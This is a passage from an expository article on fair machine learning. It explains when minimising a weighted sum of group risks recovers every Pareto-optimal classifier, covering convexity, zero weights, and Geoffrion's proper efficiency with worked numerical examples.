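# When a weighted sum of group risks recovers every Pareto-optimal classifier

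## Group risks, Pareto-optimal classifiers and the weighted-sum problem

A classifier is a rule that uses the features of a case, such as a patient's clinical notes or a loan applicant's credit history, to predict an unobserved outcome. The prediction may be a yes or no, or a probability for each possible outcome. Developers rarely write this rule by hand. Instead, they fix a class H of candidate classifiers, such as all the functions that one neural network can compute as its parameters vary, and search it for the member h that does best on past cases.

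Deciding which classifier is best requires a way to measure mistakes. A loss function assigns a number to each pair of prediction and actual outcome, with larger numbers for worse mistakes. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When the prediction is a probability p for a yes-or-no outcome, a common choice is squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole population from which the cases come.

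An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, imagine a hospital whose algorithm gives the correct diagnosis to 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients. If nine patients in ten are Blue, the overall error rate is only 14%, even though half the Red patients get a wrong diagnosis. It therefore makes sense to measure the risk of each group separately. For groups a = 1, ..., k, the group risk r_a(h) is the expected loss of a classifier h on the members of group a, and the list (r_1(h), ..., r_k(h)) is the risk vector of h. With the right-or-wrong loss, the hospital's risk vector is (0.1, 0.5).

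Legal or practical obstacles often rule out training a separate classifier for each group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lending decisions based on race or sex. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) notes that the act is also commonly read to forbid using different predictive models for different groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has a similar effect in hiring. Even where the law allows separate classifiers, a person's group may be unknown when the prediction is due, or a small group may have too few cases to train a decent classifier. One classifier then has to serve everyone, and lowering one group's risk may raise another's.

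### Dominance and the Pareto front

We can sometimes compare two classifiers without judging whose errors matter more. A classifier h' dominates h if r_a(h') ≤ r_a(h) for every group a and r_b(h') < r_b(h) for at least one group b, so switching from h to h' harms no group and helps at least one. A classifier is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if nothing in the class H dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of risk vectors of all Pareto-optimal classifiers.

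Both notions depend on H. A classifier that is efficient among linear rules may well lose that status once H also admits neural networks.

Standard fairness methods can produce inefficient models. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data, adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss and varying its strength. On all three samples, the resulting path of models lay well away from the Pareto front for men and women. Other logistic regressions would have done better for one sex without doing worse for the other.

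### A running example

Suppose the outcome is 1 for 20% of group 1 and for 80% of group 2, and that the available features do not help to tell the groups apart or to predict the outcome within either. Everyone receives the same predicted probability p, so a classifier is just a number between 0 and 1. Under squared error a member of group 1 incurs the loss (1 - p)^2 with probability 0.2 and p^2 with probability 0.8. Multiplying out and completing the square gives

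r_1 = 0.16 + (p - 0.2)^2,

and the same steps for group 2 give

r_2 = 0.16 + (p - 0.8)^2.

The 0.16 is noise. Even the ideal prediction for a group misses, because individual outcomes vary around the group's rate. The squared term is the price of predicting something other than that rate. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, derive the same split into noise plus distance for classifiers that do use features. (Their loss, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors on "yes" and on "no", so for a two-way outcome their risks are twice the ones here.)

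| p | r_1 | r_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1600 | 0.5200 |
| 0.35 | 0.1825 | 0.3625 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.8 | 0.5200 | 0.1600 |

Going from p = 0.35 to p = 0.5 raises group 1's risk by 0.0675 and lowers group 2's by 0.1125. Dominance does not rank the two choices, and whether the trade is good is a matter of opinion.

The Pareto-optimal values of p are those from 0.2 to 0.8. Any p below 0.2 is too low for both groups, and raising it to 0.2 lowers both risks, for example from (0.17, 0.65) at p = 0.1 to (0.16, 0.52). Likewise, lowering any p above 0.8 to 0.8 lowers both risks. Between 0.2 and 0.8, r_1 rises with p while r_2 falls, so any change within the interval hurts one group. Moving outside it also hurts one group, since every p below 0.2 is worse for group 2 than any p inside, and every p above 0.8 is worse for group 1.

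The trade-off exists because the groups have different outcome rates and the classifier's inputs don't reveal who belongs to which group. It disappears if either condition is removed. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the class of classifiers, the front shrinks to a single point if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide. The front approaches a single point as the features come close to revealing the group. The groups' risks at that point may still differ, because one group's outcomes may be noisier.

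### Attainable and upper risk sets

Most of the theory concerns sets of risk vectors rather than classifiers. The attainable risk set contains every risk vector that some classifier in H produces. In the running example it is a curve in the plane from (0.20, 0.80) at p = 0 to (0.80, 0.20) at p = 1. The Pareto front is the part of this curve between (0.16, 0.52) and (0.52, 0.16).

The upper risk set adds every vector that is at least as bad for all groups as some attainable one, which fills in the whole region above and to the right of the curve. No p produces the vector (0.3, 0.3), for example, but it is in the upper risk set because p = 0.5 does better for both groups. The added vectors don't change the front, because each is worse than an attainable one for at least one group and better for none. They give the set a simpler shape to reason about. The optimisation literature uses other names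 for these sets. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) call the attainable set the image set in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, a study of structural design, and *Convergence analysis of a norm minimization-based convex vector optimization algorithm* (2023) calls the upper risk set the "upper image".

De Weer and colleagues also define a looser kind of optimality, which the theory needs. A classifier is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other classifier in H is strictly better for every group at once. Every Pareto-optimal classifier meets this condition, and some others do too. For example, suppose the classifier in the running example now knows each person's group and predicts 0.2 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2. Its risk vector is (0.16, 0.25). No classifier can bring group 1's risk below 0.16, so none is strictly better for both groups, and this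 one is weakly Pareto-optimal. It is not Pareto-optimal, because predicting 0.8 for group 2 would change the vector to (0.16, 0.16). When both groups must share one p, the same values of p, 0.2 to 0.8, meet both definitions.

### The weighted-sum problem

Training procedures minimise one number, and a risk vector has k of them. The usual way to get from k numbers to one is to choose a weight μ_a for each group, with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to 1, and then to

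minimise μ_1 r_1(h) + ... + μ_k r_k(h) over all h in H.

This is the weighted-sum problem, also known as linear scalarisation. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 does not restrict the solutions, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the minimiser unchanged. A group with weight zero has no influence on the result. Martinez and colleagues require every weight μ_a to be positive, whereas De Weer and colleagues and Tanji and colleagues also allow zero weights. This difference determines whether the weighted sum can recover some classifiers.

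Ordinary classifier training pools the data from all groups and minimises the average loss over the n cases. If n_a of the cases come from group a, that group's total loss is n_a times its average loss, so the overall average loss is the sum over groups of n_a/n times the average loss within group a. As Tanji and colleagues note, pooled training is therefore the weighted-sum problem with each group's weight equal to its share of the sample, and with averages over the data in place of the true group risks.

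Suppose the running example has 900 cases from group 1 and 100 from group 2. If the sample mirrors the true rates, the best single prediction under squared error is the overall outcome rate, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The group risks are then about 0.164 and 0.452. Group 1 counts nine times as much as group 2 because it has nine times as many cases, not because anyone chose that weight. A group that is over-represented in the sample relative to the population also gets extra weight.

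In *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019) predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups formed by age, ethnicity and whether the patient in fact died. Non-white patients under 55 who died made up 0.4% of the sample, and pooled training classified 23.4% of them correctly. Rebalancing, which samples equally from all eight groups, raised this group's weight from 0.004 to 0.125 and its accuracy to 76.1%. In the largest group, white patients over 55 who survived, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.0%, and accuracy over all patients fell from 89.5% to 78.9%. The pooled classifier's 89.5% was less than a point better than predicting survival for everybody, since about 88.6% of the patients survived. The smallest group's figures are uncertain, with a spread of about nine points either way, but its gain was much larger than that, and only the weights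 had changed.

The groups in that experiment are defined partly by the outcome, which is legitimate as long as each combination of sex and outcome counts as a group with its own risk. If the groups are only men and women but the weights also vary with the outcome, the objective is no longer a weighted sum of the two group risks. Tanji and colleagues warn that such schemes, which are common in the fairness literature, can lose Pareto efficiency.

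### Does every Pareto-optimal classifier have weights?

Dominance rules out the wasteful classifiers, but in the running example it leaves every p from 0.2 to 0.8. Choosing among these requires deciding how much each group's errors matter, which training data cannot settle. Liang and colleagues describe several possible decision-makers. A utilitarian minimises the average error in the population. A Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the larger of the two group errors, which gives the classifier known in machine learning as minimax. An egalitarian minimises the gap between the two errors. With 90% of people in group 1, the utilitarian chooses p = 0.26, while the other two choose p = 0.5. Liang and colleagues take no position on who is right. (Their own fairness-accuracy frontier is sometimes larger than the Pareto front, because it counts a narrower gap as an improvement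 in itself and so can include classifiers that are worse for both groups.) Fallah and colleagues note that 0.9 is the natural weight for a group with 90% of the population, but that a planner who does not want the smaller group overshadowed might prefer 0.5.

The case for computing the whole front is that the decision may belong to a regulator, a hospital board or the public. The developer's job is then to lay out the available trade-offs, which Fallah and colleagues call the "menu", rather than hand over one classifier whose weights depend on how the data happened to be collected.

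Any training procedure that can count some cases more heavily than others can solve the weighted-sum problem, so a developer can run it for many settings of the weights and list the resulting risk vectors for people to choose from. But if a Pareto-optimal classifier is not a solution for any weights, the list will omit it, however fine the grid. Nothing in the output would show the omission, so the people choosing would assume the list is complete.

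The question is whether each Pareto-optimal h in H has weights μ_1, ..., μ_k for which it solves the weighted-sum problem. In the running example, this means finding a pair of weights for each p from 0.2 to 0.8 that makes that p the minimiser.

Whether a weighted sum of objectives can recover every Pareto-optimal point is an old question. In *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) worked with the Pareto curve of subgroup accuracies. They looked for a point on it by measuring how far each group fell short of its own best accuracy, but did not ask whether weights on the group losses reach every point. Martinez and colleagues posed that question in 2020, treating each group's risk as a separate objective. They answered that positive weights do reach every point, provided that the class of classifiers and the risks are convex.

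## Why convexity gives every Pareto-optimal classifier a set of weights

Martinez and colleagues' answer is almost right. If the class and the group risks are convex, every Pareto-optimal classifier solves the weighted-sum problem for some weights, but for a few classifiers one of those weights has to be zero. The proof is short and shows where convexity is needed and how a zero weight can arise. The converse, that a solution of the weighted-sum problem is Pareto-optimal, is easier to prove and does not depend on convexity, so it comes first.

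### Positive weights always lead to a Pareto-optimal classifier

Suppose that every weight is positive and that h* minimises μ_1 r_1(h) + ... + μ_k r_k(h) over H. If some classifier h in H dominated h*, we would have r_a(h) ≤ r_a(h*) for every group a and r_b(h) < r_b(h*) for at least one group b. Multiplying each inequality by its group's weight and adding them would then give h a smaller weighted sum than h*, because μ_b is positive. This contradicts the choice of h* as a minimiser, so h* is Pareto-optimal.

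This argument holds for any H and any loss, including neural networks, decision trees, a list of five hand-written rules and the right-or-wrong loss. For models outside their theory, Martinez and colleagues likewise note that without convexity the solutions still lie on the Pareto front, though they may cover only part of it. The argument requires h* to be an exact minimiser. Gradient descent on a neural network can stop at a classifier whose weighted sum is higher than the lowest in H, and then another member of H may well have lower risk for every group.

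The proof breaks down if b, the group that h improves, has weight zero, because the improvement then doesn't change the weighted sum. A minimiser under nonnegative weights is still at least weakly Pareto-optimal. If h were strictly better than h* for every group, it would be better for some group with a positive weight, which must exist because the weights add up to 1, and its weighted sum would be smaller than that of h*. *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Könen and Stiglmayr, 2025) quotes both results as a single theorem from a textbook by Ehrgott. By the same theorem, a minimiser under positive weights is also properly efficient, which means that there is a finite limit to how much one group could gain per unit of loss to another.

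If a group has zero weight, a solution to the weighted-sum problem may not be Pareto-optimal. In the running example, the group-aware classifier predicts 0.2 for everyone in group 1 and some number q for everyone in group 2. With weights (1, 0), only group 1's risk counts, and it is 0.16 whatever q is, so every q from 0 to 1 solves the weighted-sum problem. But only q = 0.8 is Pareto-optimal, and q = 0, for example, gives group 2 a risk of 0.80. *"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim, Kojima and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in economics, where people's utilities are maximised instead of risks being minimised. Its set of possible utilities has a vertical edge. If all the weight is on person 1, every point on the edge is a maximiser, but every point below the top one gives person 2 less utility with no gain for person 1.

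If h* is the only minimiser of the weighted sum, it is Pareto-optimal even when some weights are zero. Any h that dominated h* would have a weighted sum no larger than that of h*, so it would be a minimiser too. In the running example, suppose everyone has to share one prediction p. The weights (1, 0) then give the sum 0.16 + (p − 0.2)², whose only minimiser is p = 0.2, so p = 0.2 is Pareto-optimal.

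### Averaging classifiers makes the upper risk set convex

The converse starts from a Pareto-optimal classifier and has to find weights for it. This is where the two convexity assumptions come in. The first is that H is a convex class: if h' and h'' belong to H, then so does the classifier that predicts λh'(x) + (1 − λ)h''(x) for each case x, for any λ between 0 and 1. Not every familiar model qualifies, since the average of two logistic regressions is usually not a logistic regression. The second assumption is that each group risk is convex, so that the averaged classifier does no worse than the average of the two risks:

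r_a(λh' + (1 − λ)h'') ≤ λ r_a(h') + (1 − λ) r_a(h'').

Squared error has this property. In the running example, the predictions 0.2 and 0.8 average to 0.5, which gives each group a risk of 0.25. This is lower than 0.34, the average of each group's risks at 0.2 and 0.8.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. To see that the upper risk set is convex, take two vectors u and v in it. By the definition of the set there are classifiers h' and h'' with r_a(h') ≤ u_a and r_a(h'') ≤ v_a for every group a. Let h_λ be their average with weights λ and 1 − λ. It belongs to H because the class is convex, and because the risks are convex,

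r_a(h_λ) ≤ λ r_a(h') + (1 − λ) r_a(h'') ≤ λu_a + (1 − λ)v_a.

So each group's risk under h_λ is at most the corresponding entry of λu + (1 − λ)v, which puts that vector in the upper risk set. This holds for every λ from 0 to 1, so the set contains the whole segment from v to u.

The attainable risk set need not be convex, and in the running example it is not. Halfway between the two ends of its curve, (0.20, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.20), lies (0.5, 0.5), which no p produces. But p = 0.5 gives (0.25, 0.25), which is better for both groups. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all attainable risk vectors. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proves that, under convexity, the points the hull adds are never Pareto-optimal. The proof uses the same averaging argument. A point of the hull is a weighted average of attainable vectors, and the classifier that averages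 the corresponding predictions with the same weights does at least as well for every group.

### A supporting hyperplane supplies the weights

Let h* be a Pareto-optimal classifier with risk vector r*, and let U be the upper risk set, which we now know is convex.

The vector r* lies on the boundary of U. If it were in the interior, we could lower all k of its entries by the same small ε > 0 and stay inside U. Some classifier would then have a risk of at most r*_a − ε for every group a, so it would dominate h*.

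At every boundary point, a convex set has a supporting hyperplane. For two groups a hyperplane is a line and for three groups it is a plane; it is supporting if it passes through the point and leaves the whole set on one side. A ruler laid against the rim of a plate does this. Without convexity there may be no such hyperplane. If the rim has a dent, no straight ruler can touch the bottom of the dent without crossing the plate somewhere else. In symbols, there are numbers c_1, ..., c_k, not all zero, such that

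c_1 u_1 + ... + c_k u_k ≥ c_1 r*_1 + ... + c_k r*_k for every u in U.

Together these numbers form the hyperplane's normal, the direction at right angles to it.

None of the c_a can be negative. Start from r* and raise the entry for group a by 1, leaving the others alone. The new vector is worse for group a and no better for anyone, so it belongs to U and the inequality applies to it. Everything cancels except c_a ≥ 0. Now divide each c_a by the sum of them all, which is positive, and call the result μ_a. These are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Every attainable risk vector belongs to U, so

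μ_1 r_1(h) + ... + μ_k r_k(h) ≥ μ_1 r_1(h*) + ... + μ_k r_k(h*) for every h in H,

and h* solves the weighted-sum problem with these weights.

The proof uses U instead of the attainable set alone to rule out negative weights. In the running example, a line also touches the curve at p = 0, a prediction that is too low for both groups. That line corresponds to weights of 4/3 and −1/3, so minimising the weighted sum would reward errors on group 2. U also includes the vectors above and to the right of the curve, so lines like this one cut through U and are excluded.

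The proof uses convexity of the class and of the risks only to make U convex, which guarantees that the hyperplane exists. It uses Pareto optimality only to put r* on the boundary. Weak Pareto optimality would be enough for that, because the classifier in the ε step is strictly better for every group. Together with the easy direction, this shows that when U is convex, the classifiers that solve the weighted-sum problem for some nonnegative weights are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones. Neussel and Stein (2025) state the theorem in this form in *On Supportedness-Promoting Image Space Transformations in Multiobjective Optimization*. They assume directly that U is convex, a property they call "convexlike", and treat convex classes and convex objectives as one way to get it.

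Han and colleagues state that every weakly Pareto-optimal classifier is Pareto-optimal when the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is. They argue that if h dominates h*, then the average of h and h* is strictly better than h* for every group, so h* was not even weakly Pareto-optimal. This holds only if the two classifiers make different predictions for at least some members of each group. For example, the group-aware classifier that predicts 0.2 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2 is only weakly Pareto-optimal. Averaging it with the classifier that dominates it, which predicts 0.2 and 0.8, changes nothing for group 1 because both predict 0.2 there.

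### Where the proof leaves room for a zero

The proof shows that c_a ≥ 0, and this cannot be strengthened to c_a > 0. If c_a is zero, the hyperplane is parallel to group a's axis, which happens at the ends of the front in the running example. At one end, where p = 0.2, the risk vector is (0.16, 0.52). No classifier has a lower risk for group 1, so the line that touches U there is the vertical line r_1 = 0.16, whose weights are (1, 0).

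No other weights select p = 0.2, because when μ_2 is above zero the weighted sum is minimised at 0.2μ_1 + 0.8μ_2, which is larger than 0.2. So p = 0.2 is Pareto-optimal but no pair of positive weights selects it, even though the constant predictions between 0 and 1 form a convex class and squared error is convex. The theorem of Martinez and colleagues requires positive weights, so it is too strong. They prove only the shape of the front. For the existence of the weights, they cite a 1968 paper by Geoffrion, whose theorem is about properly efficient classifiers, those with a bounded trade-off between groups.

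Papers differ on whether "supported" allows zero weights. Neussel and Stein call a point supported if it is optimal for some nonnegative weights, which is the meaning used here. Könen and Stiglmayr reserve "supported" for positive weights and call an efficient solution "weakly supported" if it is optimal only when at least one weight is zero.

### Weights as exchange rates

With two groups, the risk vectors that share the same value of μ_1 r_1 + μ_2 r_2 lie on a straight line with slope −μ_1/μ_2. Minimizing the weighted sum means sliding this line down and to the left as far as it can go while still touching the attainable set. In its final position the line touches the front, and if the front is smooth there, the two have the same slope. *Multi-objective least-squares*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd and Lall, uses this picture to explain why changing the relative weight of two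 objectives traces out the whole trade-off curve.

In the running example, the minimiser is p = 0.2μ_1 + 0.8μ_2, the weighted average of the two groups' outcome rates. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give p = 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. Martinez and colleagues derive the general version for classifiers that use features and face no other restriction. The best prediction for a case with features x is the average of the groups' outcome rates at x, with each group weighted in proportion to μ_a times the frequency of x within that group.

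As p increases, r_1 changes at the rate 2(p − 0.2) and r_2 at the rate 2(p − 0.8), so the front's slope is (p − 0.8)/(p − 0.2). At p = 0.35 this is −0.45/0.15 = −3, which equals the line's slope, −0.75/0.25. The weighted sum at any p is 0.2275 + (p − 0.35)², which is never less than 0.2275, so the whole curve lies on or above the line.

| p | risk vector | slope of the front | weights (μ_1, μ_2) |
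|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.1600, 0.5200) | vertical | (1, 0) |
| 0.26 | (0.1636, 0.4516) | −9 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 0.35 | (0.1825, 0.3625) | −3 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.5 | (0.2500, 0.2500) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.8 | (0.5200, 0.1600) | 0 | (0, 1) |

The slope gives the rate at which group 2's risk falls as group 1's rises, which near p = 0.35 is about three to one. If group 1's risk is weighted three times as heavily as group 2's, a tiny change at that rate leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Slightly larger steps in either direction increase it. Moving to p = 0.36 raises group 1's risk by 0.0031 and lowers group 2's by only 0.0089, which is less than three times as much. Moving to p = 0.34 lowers group 1's risk by only 0.0029 and raises group 2's by 0.0091, which is more than three times as much.

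The same reading helps quantify disagreements that dominance cannot settle, such as the choice between p = 0.35 and p = 0.5. Moving from the first to the second lowers group 2's risk by about 1.67 times as much as it raises group 1's, so anyone who prefers p = 0.5 must weight group 1's risk less than 1.67 times as heavily as group 2's. The same reading can be used to audit a trained classifier. Pooled training on 900 cases from group 1 and 100 from group 2 produced p = 0.26, where the slope is −9. Whoever deploys that classifier is in effect declining, perhaps without knowing it, any small change that raises group 1's average risk by 0.001 unless it lowers group 2's by at least 0.009. With more than two groups, the ratio μ_a/μ_b has the same meaning for each pair, provided that the other groups' risks stay fixed and the front is smooth.

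On a smooth, curved front like this one, each trade-off has its own weights, and a small change in the weights moves the classifier only a little, so a fine grid of weights approximates the whole front well. Han and colleagues did this with US census data, fitting linear models that predict the logarithm of income. They tried 10,001 weights for each of 400 combinations of state, feature and pair of groups. Linear models form a convex class and squared error is convex, so the sweep could miss only the trade-offs that fall between those of neighbouring weights.

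### Corners, edges and ties

Fronts can also consist of straight edges that meet at corners. Suppose a developer has three classifiers with risk vectors A = (0.1, 0.4), B = (0.2, 0.2) and C = (0.4, 0.1), and can choose among them at random for each case, with any fixed probabilities. The attainable vectors then fill the triangle ABC, and the front consists of the edge from A to B, with slope −2, and the edge from B to C, with slope −1/2.

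The weighted sums of the three corners are easy to write down:

- A: 0.1μ_1 + 0.4μ_2 = 0.4 − 0.3μ_1
- B: 0.2μ_1 + 0.2μ_2 = 0.2
- C: 0.4μ_1 + 0.1μ_2 = 0.1 + 0.3μ_1

B is at least as good as A when μ_1 ≤ 2/3 and at least as good as C when μ_1 ≥ 1/3, so B is optimal for every μ_1 from 1/3 to 2/3. B has a range of weights because it is a corner. A line through B can pivot without cutting into the set, and each position of the line corresponds to a different pair of weights. Starting from B, lowering either group's risk by 0.1 raises the other's by 0.2. Neither change lowers the weighted sum if the ratio of the weights is between 1/2 and 2. Two board members who argue for μ_1 = 0.4 and μ_1 = 0.6 would therefore both choose B.

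On an edge, by contrast, all the points share one set of weights. At μ_1 = 2/3 the corners A and B both have a weighted sum of 0.2, and so does every point between them. The midpoint (0.15, 0.3) gives 2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. The midpoint is Pareto-optimal, so by the theorem it has weights, but μ_1 = 2/3 is the only value that works, and at that value it ties with the whole edge. A solver may return any point on the edge, depending on where it started or on rounding error, and many solvers for problems with straight edges stop at a corner.

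A sweep over weights can therefore miss many Pareto-optimal risk vectors. If μ_1 runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the first four settings return C, the next three return B and the last four return A. A finer grid would produce the same three risk vectors. The sweep misses the edges because almost every choice of weights has a corner as its only solution, even though every point on the edges satisfies the theorem.

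Bachtler (2026) proves in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that the weights for which a given risk vector is optimal form a closed convex set. Bachtler assumes that the convex hull of U is closed and that a minimiser exists for every choice of weights. The supporting-hyperplane argument does not require either assumption, because it starts from a given classifier. With two groups, the set is an interval of values of μ_1, which may shrink to a single value. Here the intervals are [2/3, 1] for A, [1/3, 2/3] for B and [0, 1/3] for C, and together they cover every possible weight. A point inside an edge has exactly the weights shared by the corners at its two ends, so the midpoint of AB has only 2/3. Bachtler also proves that it is enough to solve the problem at the endpoints of these intervals, here 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, as long as one collects all the minimisers at each. Ordinary training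 software does not do this, because it returns only one minimiser.

When convexity guarantees that weights recover a Pareto-optimal classifier, that classifier minimises the weighted sum for those weights, but it may not be the only minimiser. Han and colleagues point out that several predictors can have the same risk vector, particularly in models with more parameters than the data can pin down. Which of these the solver finds makes no difference to the groups' average losses. A tie along an edge does matter, because A and B treat the two groups quite differently. A developer who wants the trade-off (0.15, 0.3) therefore needs another method. Neussel and Stein describe a standard one, which minimises one objective under upper limits on the others. Minimising group 2's risk over the classifiers with r_1 ≤ 0.15 gives only (0.15, 0.3).

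## Proper efficiency and Geoffrion's theorem

No pair of positive weights selects p = 0.2 or p = 0.8 in the running example, although both predictions are Pareto-optimal. Mathematicians encountered such points around 1950 in problems with several outputs to maximise, and some of them concluded that these points should not count as good solutions. Geoffrion's theorem, which Martinez and colleagues rely on, grew out of that idea. Under convexity, positive weights can select exactly the Pareto-optimal classifiers that remain after those points are excluded.

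### A first-order gain for a second-order loss

In *Nonlinear Programming* (1951), Kuhn and Tucker gave an example with one variable x ≥ 0 and two criteria to maximise, g_1 = x and g_2 = 2x − x². Both criteria rise until x = 1, after which g_1 keeps rising and g_2 falls, so the efficient points are all x ≥ 1.

The point x = 1 is odd because g_2 is flat there. A step of size e to the right raises g_1 by e and lowers g_2 by only e². With e = 0.01, the gain is 0.01 and the loss is 0.0001, and halving the step doubles the ratio of gain to loss. The gain is called first-order because it is proportional to e, and the loss is called second-order because it is proportional to e². Kuhn and Tucker argued that accepting a second-order loss for a first-order gain would usually be natural, so x = 1 should not count as a "proper" solution. They credit C. B. Tompkins with noticing the anomaly.

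Under their definition, an efficient point is proper if no permitted direction of change brings a first-order gain on one criterion without a first-order loss on another. At x = 1 the slopes of the two criteria are 1 and 0, so moving right brings such a gain and the point is improper. At x = 1.1 the slopes are 1 and −0.2, so every direction brings a first-order loss on one criterion and the point is proper. In the running example, the prediction p = 0.2 is improper for the same reason as x = 1, because as p rises from 0.2, group 2's risk has slope −1.2 and group 1's has slope 0.

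Kuhn and Tucker proved that the proper solutions, which exclude the anomalous points, are exactly the points that maximise some weighted sum of the criteria with positive weights. Their result assumes that the criteria are differentiable and concave and that the constraints have no problematic cusps. Maximising concave criteria corresponds to minimising convex risks. Kuhn and Tucker interpreted the weights as the prices of several commodities.

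### Geoffrion's bound on trade-offs

An equally bad point can pass a test on slopes. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, gives an example with the criteria x² and −x³, again for x ≥ 0. Both slopes are zero at x = 0, so no direction brings a first-order gain and the point passes Kuhn and Tucker's test. But moving from 0 to x gains x² on one criterion and loses x³ on the other. The ratio of gain to loss is 1/x, which is 100 at x = 0.01 and grows without limit as x shrinks toward 0.

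Geoffrion therefore dropped the slopes and put a limit on the ratio itself. In terms of group risks, a classifier h* is properly Pareto-optimal, or properly efficient, if it is Pareto-optimal and there is a number M > 0 with the following property. Whenever some h in H has r_a(h) < r_a(h*) for a group a, there is another group b with r_b(h) > r_b(h*) and

r_a(h*) − r_a(h) ≤ M (r_b(h) − r_b(h*)).

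The left side is group a's gain from switching to h, and the bracket on the right is group b's loss. The same M has to work for every h and every group a. M can be large, as long as it is finite.

For each switch, only one group needs a loss comparable to the gain. Suppose a switch lowers group 1's risk by 0.1, raises group 2's by 0.05 and raises group 3's by 0.0001. The gain is 1,000 times group 3's loss but only twice group 2's, so M = 2 covers this switch. A classifier is improper only if some group's gain can become arbitrarily large relative to the loss of every group that loses. This requires infinitely many alternatives, such as all the values of p between 0.2 and 0.21, because a finite class has finitely many ratios and the largest serves as M.

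When the criteria are differentiable and Kuhn and Tucker's condition on the constraints holds, Geoffrion proves that every point that is proper in his sense is also proper in Kuhn and Tucker's. The example with x² and −x³ shows that the converse fails. The example depends on x² not being concave, and if the criteria are also concave, the two definitions agree. Klinger's *Improper Solutions of the Vector Maximum Problem* (1967) proves that every efficient point that is improper in Kuhn and Tucker's sense has an unbounded trade-off.

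### Positive weights guarantee a bound

Geoffrion's Theorem 1 concerns a classifier h* that solves the weighted-sum problem with positive weights. Every such h* is properly efficient, and one value of M that works is

M = (k − 1) × the largest ratio μ_b/μ_a between the weights of two groups.

To prove it, suppose that this M fails. Then some classifier h gives some group a a gain that is larger than M times the loss of every group that loses. For a group b that doesn't lose, r_b(h) − r_b(h*) is zero or negative, and the gain exceeds M times that as well. So for every group b other than a,

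r_a(h*) − r_a(h) > (k − 1)(μ_b/μ_a)(r_b(h) − r_b(h*)).

Multiply both sides by μ_a/(k − 1) and add up the k − 1 inequalities. The left sides add up to μ_a times group a's gain:

μ_a (r_a(h*) − r_a(h)) > the sum over b ≠ a of μ_b (r_b(h) − r_b(h*)).

Moving every term that contains h to one side shows that h has a smaller weighted sum than h*. This contradicts the choice of h* as a minimiser, so M works. The argument also covers the case in which no group's risk increases, so it proves that h* is Pareto optimal.

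Like the earlier proof of Pareto optimality under positive weights, this proof does not use convexity. The result also explains the missing endpoints, because no positive weights can select a Pareto-optimal classifier with unbounded trade-offs, whatever the class.

With two groups, the bound M is the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller, and in the running example no smaller bound would hold. At p = 0.35 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so M = 3. The step to p = 0.36 has a gain-to-loss ratio of 2.87, and smaller steps bring the ratio closer to 3 without reaching it.

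The factor k − 1 is there because several groups can share a loss. Suppose three groups have equal weights and a switch lowers group 1's risk by 0.02 while raising each of the other two by 0.01. The weighted sum doesn't change, so h* can still be a minimiser, yet group 1's gain is twice either loss. (Geoffrion's working paper of August 1967 had the looser factor k. The November version has k − 1.)

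Theorem 1 gives a bound, M, on the trade-offs between groups for a given choice of weights. Rebalancing the eight intensive-care groups in Martinez and colleagues' 2019 experiment gives each a weight of 1/8, so M = 7. At an exact minimiser, no change could then lower one group's risk by 0.07 without raising some other group's by at least 0.01. In the pooled version, the smallest group had a weight of about 0.004, so at least one of the other seven had a weight above 0.14, and the formula cannot guarantee an M below about 250. In the 2020 paper, Martinez and colleagues suggest that limiting the ratio between weights could control the marginal trade-offs between groups. By Theorem 1, if no group's weight exceeds ten times another's, M is at most 10 with two groups and at most 70 with eight.

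### With convexity, a bound guarantees positive weights

Theorem 2 adds the converse. If the class and the group risks are convex, a classifier is properly efficient if and only if it solves the weighted-sum problem for some positive weights. Theorem 1 is the "if" direction. For the "only if" direction, let h* be properly efficient with constant M.

For any group a, no h in H can make all k of these quantities smaller than they are at h*: r_a(h), and r_a(h) + M r_b(h) for each other group b. If all k were smaller at some h, the first would mean that group a gains, and the others would mean that its gain exceeds M times every other group's loss. The definition of M rules this out.

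So if these k quantities took the place of the group risks, h* would be weakly Pareto-optimal. They are also convex in h, since each is a sum of convex functions with positive coefficients. The supporting-hyperplane argument works for any k convex quantities, so there are nonnegative weights w_a1, ..., w_ak, with sum 1, for which h* minimises

w_aa r_a(h) + the sum over b ≠ a of w_ab (r_a(h) + M r_b(h)).

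Every term contains r_a(h), and the weights sum to 1, so the expression simplifies to

r_a(h) + M × the sum over b ≠ a of w_ab r_b(h).

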